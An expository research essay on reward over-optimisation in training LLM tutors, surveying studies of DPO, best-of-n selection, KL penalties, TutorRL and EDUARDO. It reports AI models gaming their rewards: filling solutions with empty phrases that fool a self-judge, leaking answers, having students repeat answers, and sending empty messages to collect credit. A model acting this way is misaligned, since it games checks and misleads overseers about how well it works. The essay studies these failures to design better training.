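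They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to earn higher proxy scores. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they could describe the gold score with two short formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

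Here $a$ determines the early gains and $b$ determines how fast they erode, with different values for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The researchers chose the first formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A larger proxy, or one trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. The gold score peaked at about the same point when a larger language model wrote the answers. Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

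They attribute the fall, which random error can't explain, mainly to answers that had become unlike those the proxy learned from. On these answers, the proxy's scores no longer tracked the gold model's.

Picking the best of four tutor messages is mild optimisation by this measure. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ selection is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 0.64 for four answers and 10 for 60,000. The formula assumes that one model writes all the answers, so it is only a rough guide for candidates from four sources. Training can move the tutor much further than choosing among four messages would.

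DPO can be over-optimised even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. The models trained with the smallest $\beta$, which constrained them least to stay near the reference model, did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, all within the first pass. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest one held up better, especially with IPO.

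The tutor has 8 billion parameters, so it is closest in size to the largest of these models. It was trained with a fairly loose anchor for one pass through the data. The timing of the peak on Reddit summaries doesn't show when it would come for tutoring. Scarlatos and colleagues could have saved the tutor at several points in that pass and compared the versions, but they checked the validation loss only at the end of each pass.

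Even if every pair were ranked correctly, a low validation loss might be weak evidence that the tutor writes good messages. Among models of the same size, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no discernible relationship between how well a model distinguished preferred summaries from rejected ones and how good its own summaries were. The DPO loss was similarly uninformative about summary quality.

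Later work has found more ways that true quality can change as selection by a proxy gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four: quality can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. Combining several reward models helps, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that it doesn't eliminate the problem.

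### Fixed candidates or fresh ones

Scarlatos and colleagues trained offline, meaning all the messages and scores existed before DPO began. In online training, the model writes new messages as it learns, a judge scores them, and the scores guide the next update. Online training can find better messages than any in the dataset, but it can also find messages that the judge scores too highly.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four public datasets, keeping the loss the same and changing only where the answers came from. The online judge had learned from the same human comparisons that the offline models trained on, so it had no extra information. With both kinds of training, performance rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point, but online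 training reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same distance. Offline models were better at identifying the preferred answer in a pair but worse at writing good answers.

Neither wider coverage nor better answers in the offline data convincingly explained the gap. Offline training did improve when it used answers close to those the starting model would write. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests this may be because offline methods measure the model's drift only on answers from another source. A tutor could then drift a long way in messages that are not in any preference pair.

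None of the candidate tutor messages came from the distilled model that DPO started from. GPT-4o's messages were probably close to what that model would write, because it had learned to imitate them, but messages from the human tutors and the two prompted Llama models may not have been. Adding a few candidates from the distilled model would be an easy improvement to try.

Going fully online with LLMKT as the judge would be riskier. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, with a large reward model standing in for the true judge and a second reward model trained on the true judge's preferences. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the true judge scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's. These prompts were of a different kind from those used in training.

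| Training | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, with pairs labelled by the true judge | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Online, scored by the true judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Online, scored by the learned judge | 58.5% | 52.2% |

Online training did best with the true judge, but with the learned judge the 70B model ended up hardly better than it started. During training, the learned judge's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that online training did well with a learned judge. Sun and colleagues think that simply fitting a reward model to the preference data is probably not enough, so the difference may be due to the quality of the learned judge.

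The offline row doesn't match the tutor's training either, because the true judge labelled those pairs. LLMKT and GPT-4o labelled the tutor's pairs, and LLMKT's own training data came from simulated students. Training offline keeps optimisation from finding new errors in LLMKT, but it leaves the errors already in the labels.

A middle course is to train in rounds, collecting new judgements of the latest model's answers and retraining the proxy before each round. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that, for a given total distance from the starting model, the benefit should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each extra round adds less. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using small models and a larger model in place of human judges. After the first round, models that had moved far from the start scored below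 zero on the true measure. By the fourth, models that had moved equally far scored above zero, although some overoptimisation remained and the gains had mostly levelled off after the third.

The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original model each time. Models trained further from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better proxy. So if a tutor has learned a bad behaviour from LLMKT, restarting from the distilled model would probably be safer than trying to correct the behaviour with more training.

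In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, every round used new judgements from the larger model that stood in for people. The equivalent for a tutor would be to collect real students' answers to the trained tutor's own messages. Scoring those messages with an unchanged LLMKT would show which ones it rates highly, but not whether its predictions are right.

Training for one round on fixed candidates probably limits the damage, because people and general-purpose language models wrote the candidates without seeing LLMKT's scores. Suppose LLMKT gives 0.95 to any message that praises the student three times and asks nothing. The four candidates at any point are unlikely to include such a message, so no preference pair would teach the tutor to write one. But a tutor trained online might write one by chance, get a high reward and soon learn to write mostly messages like it.

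The case is much weaker for ordinary biases, because short questions and easy steps are already among the candidates and DPO can learn to favour them without any search. The pairs show that an easier question beat a harder one, but not when a question becomes too easy. Because nothing rescored the tutor's messages during training, the tutor could also have learned to write messages that LLMKT would have rated badly, though the 0.65 shows that on average it didn't.

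Fixed candidates also limit improvement. When a student's answer was partly right, both GPT-4o and the trained tutor sometimes ignored that progress and focused on largely unrelated errors. The tutor may have learned this from GPT-4o during distillation. DPO could correct it only where another candidate handled the answer better and scored higher for doing so.

To help show how far the tutor went beyond its examples, Scarlatos and colleagues could generate the same four kinds of candidate at each point in the test dialogues and average the highest of LLMKT's four predictions. They don't report this comparison. If candidates average about 0.47 and vary by 0.17 at each point, the best of four would average roughly 0.65, the same as the trained tutor. The tutor would then have learned to write messages that score about as high on LLMKT's predictions as the best candidates. If the best of four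 averaged 0.55, the tutor would have gone well beyond its examples, to messages for which there is less reason to trust LLMKT's predictions.

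## When a higher predicted outcome stops meaning a better one

The worry that more training could raise a tutor's predicted score while its students learn less rests on four premises:

1. Training raises the predicted chance of a correct reply.
2. Some messages have a high predicted chance and teach little.
3. Training can make those messages more common.
4. Nothing else in the training objective penalises them enough to prevent this.

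Scarlatos and colleagues measured the rise in the prediction, from 0.47 to 0.65 on new dialogues. The other premises are harder to check without students. Several theorems are relevant to them, but most concern AI systems in general, and their assumptions don't always fit a tutor.

Even if all four premises are true, students may still benefit. If easy questions replace messages that taught less, learning goes up along with the predicted outcome.

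### A tutor with three moves

These invented figures describe a tutor that can do only three things. Learning here means the rise in a student's chance of solving a similar problem alone a week later.

| Move | Share of messages before training | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Try again" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| A guided step | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A trivial sum | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

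Suppose too that the predictions are accurate, so the only fault is in the target. Training uses the objective behind DPO, with the prediction as the reward and $\beta$ as the weight on the KL penalty. The tutor that maximises this objective is found by multiplying each starting share by $e^{\text{prediction}/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this is the only optimum when there are finitely many possible outputs.

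With a weight of 0.5, "try again" gets 0.50 × $e^{0.7}$ ≈ 1.01, the guided step gets 1.49, and the trivial sum gets 0.33. Dividing each by their total gives the second row below.

| Penalty weight | "Try again" | Guided step | Trivial sum | Average prediction | Average learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 53% | 12% | 0.55 | 0.060 |
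| 0.2 | 16% | 51% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.021 |

At a weight of 0.5, the tutor sets more than twice as many trivial sums as before, yet students learn more because the guided step has also replaced "try again". Learning peaks at a weight of about 0.4. By 0.2, learning is slightly below its starting level, although the predicted outcome has risen by 0.18. The trained tutor's predicted outcome happens to rise by the same amount, but the figures in this example are invented, and others could just as easily have shown a large gain in learning for the same rise.

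*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that the odds between any two outputs depend only on their starting odds and the difference in their scores, for a given weight. The trivial sum starts at 1 to 9 against the guided step and scores 0.35 higher. At a weight of 0.1, that difference multiplies its odds by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, which makes them nearly 4 to 1 in its favour, regardless of how much either move teaches.

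These weights can't be compared with the $\beta$ of 0.1 in the tutor study, and the last row doesn't predict what that study's tutor does. The example applies the penalty to raw predictions and assumes training runs until it finds the best solution. Scarlatos and colleagues combined the predictions with rubric grades, reduced the result to wins and losses, and stopped training after about 150 updates.

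### Messages that score high and teach little

Such messages very likely exist. "What is 10 times 50?" is probably one for most students learning about profit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that almost any proxy will sometimes favour the worse of two options.

They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true goal. A tutor's policy is the set of probabilities with which it writes each message. Raising an unhackable proxy could never lower the true goal, however training raised it. But if a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true goal does or rate them all the same.

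Even when the predictions put the three moves in the right order, a tutor with a higher average prediction can teach less. Suppose the trivial sum teaches 0.11, slightly more than the guided step, so that the order is right. A tutor that always gives the guided step has an average prediction of 0.60 and average learning of 0.10. A tutor that says "try again" half the time and sets the sum half the time has a higher average prediction, 0.65, but its students learn only 0.065 on average. To rule this out, the gaps between the moves' predictions must also be in proportion to the gaps in learning.

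Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies always exist when there is only a finite list of policies. In the altered example, a tutor that had to make the same move every time would be safe. This result doesn't apply to a language model, because training can adjust its probabilities by any amount. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help either, since the theorem that rules out useful unhackable proxies also covers those policies.

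The theorem assumes finite sets of situations and actions but almost nothing else about the task. It is this general because it defines "hackable" very strictly. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever go from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Their result makes it very unlikely that anyone could prove the tutor's proxy safe for all purposes, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous the proxy is.

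Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make stronger assumptions and reach a more definite conclusion. In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but gives a robot a score to maximise that counts only some of them. If the robot settles on a best solution, the things left out of the score fall to their minimum, because any resources still spent on them could be used to raise the score further.

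Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If no quantity can go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

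A student's time and effort are limited in tutoring. A student who spends a minute on an easy step can't spend it practising how to choose a method, and the next-answer score doesn't include that practice. But good teaching doesn't always involve this trade-off, since a clear explanation can raise both the score and how much the student learns.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, near the starting point, optimising the things that matter most there makes the person better off, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. The guaranteed loss comes later, when further gains in the score are worth less or take more resources, and only if something the score leaves out can fall far enough. The three-move tutor fits this pattern, since it first replaces "try again" with a better move and then replaces the guided step with a worse one.

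### Whether training can reach them

A high-scoring bad message does no harm if the tutor almost never writes it. The candidate messages for the trained tutor included easy questions, so these were readily available during training. It is less clear that training also reached useless questions, since Scarlatos and colleagues judged most of the tutor's tasks to be nontrivial.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which for the tutor would be the reference model, and call it hackable if maximising it yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. This definition is closer to the practical worry than one based on a single misranked pair.

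The original three-move tutor meets both conditions. Before training, the correlation between prediction and learning across its messages is 0.52. When trained to maximise the prediction with no penalty, the tutor sets only trivial sums, which teach nothing. When trained with a penalty weight of 0.1, it writes messages for which the correlation is −0.89. This is because it almost never says "Try again", and of the two moves it still uses often, the one with the higher prediction teaches less.

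Laidlaw and colleagues ran one experiment in a traffic simulator where average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives like a person. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the drivers behind them stuck. The same pattern appeared in all five of their test environments. In the language model environment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward, which fell from 16.4 to 9.2 when they optimised a smaller reward model without a penalty.

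Even with an accurate predictor, a higher predicted outcome can mean a worse real one, because accuracy is averaged over the messages in the test data. Suppose a predictor correctly gives every ordinary message 0.50, but gives 0.95 to one kind of message whose real chance is 0.15. If the reference model writes that kind once in a thousand messages, it adds only 0.0008 to the average error, which few tests would detect. Optimising the prediction with a penalty weight of 0.2 keeps the bad kind below 1% of the tutor's messages. At 0.1 its share reaches 8%, and at 0.05 it reaches 89%, although the predictor's average error on the reference model's messages hasn't changed.

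Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the true gain:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each $\Delta$ is a gain over the base policy. Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and $r$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward, all measured under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence, like KL divergence, measures distance from the base policy, but it rises much faster when a rare message becomes common.

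For the three-move tutor with a penalty weight of 0.5, the prediction rises by 0.37 standard deviations and the distance term subtracts 0.33. The formula guarantees that learning rises by at least 0.0036, and the actual rise is 0.0048. At weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the formula's lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee a gain, and learning falls.

To use this formula for a real tutor, we need to know $r$, and measuring how well predictions correlate with learning requires data from students. Nobody has measured this for LLMKT. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) turns a similar limit into an objective that a model can be trained on directly, but that objective also depends on $r$.

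Small changes can also add up over a conversation. In simulated diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a controller could give only slightly less insulin than the original at each decision and still leave patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a tutor that makes every question a little easier might look nearly unchanged in each message, while its students never get to put the steps together. Scarlatos and colleagues scored single messages, so their method would not detect this.

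### What the reference model can prevent

Two parts of the tutor's objective could limit how far it raises the predicted outcome without improving the real one: the rubric and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rubric only weakly discourages easy questions because GPT-4o can give them full marks, though stronger constraints are possible.

Such penalties can work well. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty. However, they chose that penalty using the true reward, which a tutor's developers can't do without measuring learning.

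*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can fail altogether. It treats the proxy as the true utility plus an error, and whether the penalty fails depends on how common extreme errors are. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the base model while being no more useful. Such a model answers almost exactly as the base model does, but very occasionally gives an answer that the proxy vastly overrates. For example, an answer overrated by 10,000 points adds 10 to the average score if the model gives it once in a thousand times.

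A predicted probability can be off by at most 1, so a message that appears once in a thousand times can add at most 0.001 to the average. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that raising the average of a score between 0 and 1 by $\delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $2\delta^2$. For the trained tutor's rise of 0.18, this minimum is 0.065, assuming that the test messages were typical of what each model writes. The true divergence could be far larger.

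Ordinary failure is still possible. Every score in the three-move example lies between 0 and 1, and learning fell by more than half.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes utility grow without limit. This reassuring result doesn't apply to the tutor, because there must be some limit to what a student can learn from one message, and the error isn't independent of the learning. Because the trivial sum is so easy, it teaches nothing and has the largest gap between prediction and learning.

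Even a predictor that is right on average at every level of message quality can fail to pick out the best messages. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors average zero at each level of quality, but only middling options have any errors. The highest scores then go to middling options that happened to be overrated, so even very strict selection misses the best options.

They tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests the catastrophic case may be rare at present. They think the overoptimisation other researchers have measured more likely comes from a link between error and quality, and a tutor could fail in the same way.

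DPO also weakens the protection that bounded scores provide. LLMKT's predictions cannot exceed 1, but DPO uses only which message in each pair ranked higher, so this cap does not limit how strongly the tutor comes to favour easy questions.

Bounded scores also have a drawback. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a trading program's rewards leaves it no incentive to pursue huge profits or avoid huge losses. Similarly, a message that gave a student a lasting understanding of profit could score at most 1, barely more than the 0.95 for the trivial sum.

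### How far the data allow a model to move

Where learning peaks in the three-move example depends on figures that nobody has for a real tutor. Theoretical work from 2026 covers the more general question of how far a model can usefully be optimised, given the information its proxy contains about the true goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment perfectly and does whatever maximises its proxy. They compare it with an agent that acts without any information and so achieves little, good or bad. A very capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do much worse than the uninformed agent, because it succeeds in changing things. The proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true goal to keep the capable agent above a safety threshold.

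That minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one good outcome, multiplied by the number of good outcomes the designer must pick out because most may be unattainable. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and capable pursuit of an unrelated goal scores about 0.01, including an allowance for its spread. If each outcome is attainable at most one time in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits.

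The basic theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't apply what it learns about one outcome to another. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a value. Neither describes a tutor very well, because a tutor chooses one short message at a time and a dull question is not catastrophic.

A result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law is more relevant. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can convey about the true goal, some proxy optimised at some strength does better than the best uninformed policy. The three-move tutor with a weight of 0.5 is similar, since gently optimising a flawed proxy improves on the starting point. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

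Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a similar model to relate the useful distance to the amount of data. They imagine a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them suitable. The trainer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and a KL budget $K$, the furthest the model may move from the base policy on average. The expected gain is then at most

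$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The budget matters because picking the best of $N$ random responses uses a KL divergence of about $\log N$, and the best of $N$ normal draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The data also matter, since $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The trainer has no data on the rest, so even perfect use of the comparisons can't beat picking the best of those $2pM$.

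If $\sigma = 1$ and $pM = 1{,}000$, the data allow a gain of up to 3.90, and a KL budget of 7.6 is enough to reach that ceiling. With a budget of 2, the ceiling is only 2.0, however much data is available. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the data's ceiling only to 4.45 and the useful budget to 9.9. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the distance a model may move should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the ceiling, including some with noisy labels.

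The formula shows where gains stop but not where losses begin. If the proxy gave the best possible estimate of every reward from the data, a larger budget would never do harm. Real proxies are worse estimates, and continuing to optimise them produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues measured.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any strength of selection.

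With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. These results are too close to separate the two, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ did significantly better with the larger proxies. $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse, explaining 80.3% and 57.1%. Under either of the two good fits, extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

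The fit was good even though the real rewards were not quite normal. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. They list tests with human preferences and with actual training as future work.

Training a tutor this way violates a more important assumption, that the comparisons reflect the true goal. Scarlatos and colleagues had 9,662 preference pairs, but LLMKT and GPT-4o determined the winners. Nobody compared messages by how much students had learned, so $M = 0$ and the formula allows no gain. This is too pessimistic, because correct answers and learning probably go together to some extent, as they do for the three-move tutor before training. But a hundred times as many pairs from the same two models would mainly raise the tutor's scores from those models. Justifying a move further from the reference model for the sake of learning would require comparing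 messages by what students could do afterwards.

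## Changing the measured outcome and adding constraints

A developer who can't measure learning can still make a tutor's training harder to exploit. The developer can reward the tutor for good teaching as well as for the student's predicted answer, as Scarlatos and colleagues did. Other options are to penalise the tutor for giving away answers, or to test the simulated student on something harder than the tutor's next question.

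A weighted rubric discourages messages that are easy and badly written, but a high enough predicted chance of a correct answer can outweigh it, and an easy question may still get full marks on the rubric. A penalty for handing over the answer can be made too large to offset, but it covers only that fault, and only when a judge detects it. A harder test changes which messages are rewarded. If the student has to solve a new problem alone, asking for 10 times 50 may no longer raise the tutor's reward. The result still depends on how closely the simulated student resembles a real one.

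### A graded rubric is another proxy

When a language model grades the teaching, a tutor can learn to raise the grade without teaching any better. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how this can happen in a setting where they could check the results. They trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without using the answer key. The model served as its own judge, and the reward depended on how likely it was to say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

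Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with the answer key. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions came to contain many phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times.

Averaging four judges' verdicts smoothed the reward but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the true answer worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the true answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw the answer for 1%.

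A judge of tutoring can also see the correct solution to the maths problem, which should help it catch false statements. But there is no answer key for whether a hint was useful. The closest substitute would be results from real students, and even a few might be a valuable reference point. The tutor in the main case also had less opportunity to find such phrases than this model, because it was trained offline.

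*PEARL* (2026) describes a tutor that teaches by asking questions. It addresses the narrower problem of how to combine separate grades for several aspects of teaching. If grades for encouragement range from 2 to 10 and grades for accuracy only from 9 to 10, a simple average mostly rewards encouragement. PEARL puts the grades on comparable scales before averaging them, so that the most variable aspect doesn't dominate. The tutor can still make up for a poor grade on one aspect with a good grade on another, and the grades can still be wrong.

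### When telling the answer pays

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded a tutor for the result of a whole conversation, a method called TutorRL in later work. The tutor was Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, and a fixed copy of Llama 3.1 8B played the student. The two models talked for up to 16 turns about a maths problem that the student usually got wrong. Training was online, so the tutor learned from its own conversations.

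After each conversation, the student tried the same problem eight times with the dialogue still in view. The share of correct answers, $r_{\text{sol}}$, was the first part of the reward. A larger Qwen model then judged the conversation, twice for whether the tutor gave away the answer and twice for its manner. If all four verdicts were favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The full reward was

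$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, unlike the $\lambda$ in the main case, which divides the weight between two scores. The tutor held eight conversations about each problem, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely.

A student who can look back at the answer will usually get the problem right, so telling the student the answer raises the tutor's reward unless a penalty offsets the gain. Suppose telling raises the student's success rate to 0.9 and good guidance raises it to 0.6. With no penalty, telling scores 0.3 higher than guidance. With a penalty of 0.5 and a judge that detects every case, telling scores 0.4, which is less than guidance. If the judge detects only half the cases, telling scores 0.65 on average, which is again more than guidance. For guidance to score higher, the penalty multiplied by the judge's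 detection rate has to exceed the gain from telling, which varies from problem to problem.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with several penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, with a model from another family judging the leaks:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
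| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Fixed reward of −1 after any unfavourable verdict | 12.6 | 5.3% |

The tutor with no penalty does best in the first column because it told the student the solution. Larger penalties generally reduced both the leaks and the student's success, though not smoothly. The last row uses a gate, which cancels all credit for the student's success after one unfavourable verdict, so success can't make up for a leak that the judge detects. A gated tutor that also planned its messages in private raised success by 20.5 points with leaks in 6.9% of conversations, so a gate doesn't have to reduce the student's success as much as that row suggests.

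Constraints alone don't make a tutor helpful, however, because a tutor can avoid giving away the answer by saying very little of use. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the student's success from the gated reward, the tutor leaked the answer in only 3.4% of conversations but raised success by just 7.6 points.

One of their printed examples shows what a penalty can miss. A student meant to press the $x^2$ key on a calculator, pressed the square root key instead and got 9. The tutor trained with a penalty of 0.75 says the right key would have given 81. It says it isn't giving the answer away, asks the student for the answer, and then congratulates the student on working it out alone. The paper presents this as good guidance, but the tutor has told the student the answer, and that answer is wrong because the student must have typed 81, whose square is 6,561. The answer check would have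 given this conversation no credit for success. Neither of the judge's prompts covers whether the tutor's mathematics is correct.

Leak rates also depend heavily on the judge and the standard used, so a low rate means little without the definition behind it. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) later tested the same untrained Qwen model and a TutorRL tutor in its own simulation, with a different judge. It recorded handover in 93% of conversations before TutorRL training and 83% after it, whereas the earlier study had found 29% for the untrained model. The two studies also gave the tutor different instructions, so these figures can't show which judge was right.

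### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, argued that TutorRL tested the wrong thing. They kept Llama 3.1 8B as the student but changed the test so that telling the student the answer would no longer help. They called the resulting method EDUARDO and used it to train tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

The first change was a near-transfer test, which used variants of the tutored problems that the tutor was never given. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each variant by changing the numbers or the story while keeping the solution structure. For example, one problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant uses 34,034 instead. Gemini then solved each variant without access to the intended answer, and Macina and colleagues kept the variant only if the two answers matched.

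They also hid the tutor's messages during the test by replacing each one with "(hidden)", so the student could see only its own messages. If the tutor had explained a method and the student had just replied "OK", the student could not see any of the explanation during the test.

Finally, they added two pass-or-fail gates. An open Qwen model judged whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether the tutor had handed over the solution, voting three times on each question. The handover gate is stricter than a ban on stating the answer. A tutor fails if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or if it lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing the key step as a question doesn't prevent a fail. The strawberry question, 50 divided by 2, might still pass, because that student had already made an attempt and the gate allows a tutor to name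 a method after that.

To calculate the reward, the program first has the student try the variant 16 times with no tutoring, which gives a success rate $p_{\text{pre}}$. After the conversation the student tries it 16 more times with the tutor's messages hidden, which gives $p_{\text{post}}$. The gain is

$$g = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}}, \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

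and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} g\,\gamma & \text{if both gates pass and } g > 0, \\ g & \text{if both gates pass and } g \le 0, \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the student gets 4 of the 16 attempts right beforehand and 10 afterwards. The success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.625, half of the possible improvement, so $g = 0.5$. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward when the tutor writes too much. It stays at 1 if each message stays within 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the private reasoning behind it within 512. If every message were twice its limit, $\gamma$ would be 0.5 and the reward 0.25. If the tutor gave away the solution and the judge noticed, the reward would be −0.2 whatever the gain.

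This improves on TutorRL because the gate and the test no longer favour opposite behaviour. Suppose the student gains 0.24 whether the tutor guides or tells, and the judge catches only one handover in ten. Telling then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.20, which is less than the 0.24 for guiding. Even a poor judge therefore pushes the tutor towards guiding, as long as telling brings no extra gain. This let Macina and colleagues use one setting for every size of tutor.

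A side effect of the fixed penalty is that a tutor gets a lower reward for confusing the student than for handing over the solution if the confusion cuts the success rate by more than 0.2. This can't happen often, because the student solved only 28% of the variants beforehand on average, so the success rate usually had little room to fall.

During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors get round the test in other ways. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the part of the dialogue that stays visible. Others sent messages with no content and were credited with the gain the student made unaided. The final accuracy gate also rejects tutors that dictate what the student should write or never engage with the problem.

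### The same score from different tutors

Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full recipe and then with one part removed at a time, to find out what each part did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the reward, judged the handovers and graded the teaching. A separate model, trained to recognise good teaching, compared the tutors' messages with those of the human tutors in MathDial.

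| Version | Gain on the new problem | Handover | Teaching grade (1–5) | Preferred to the human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
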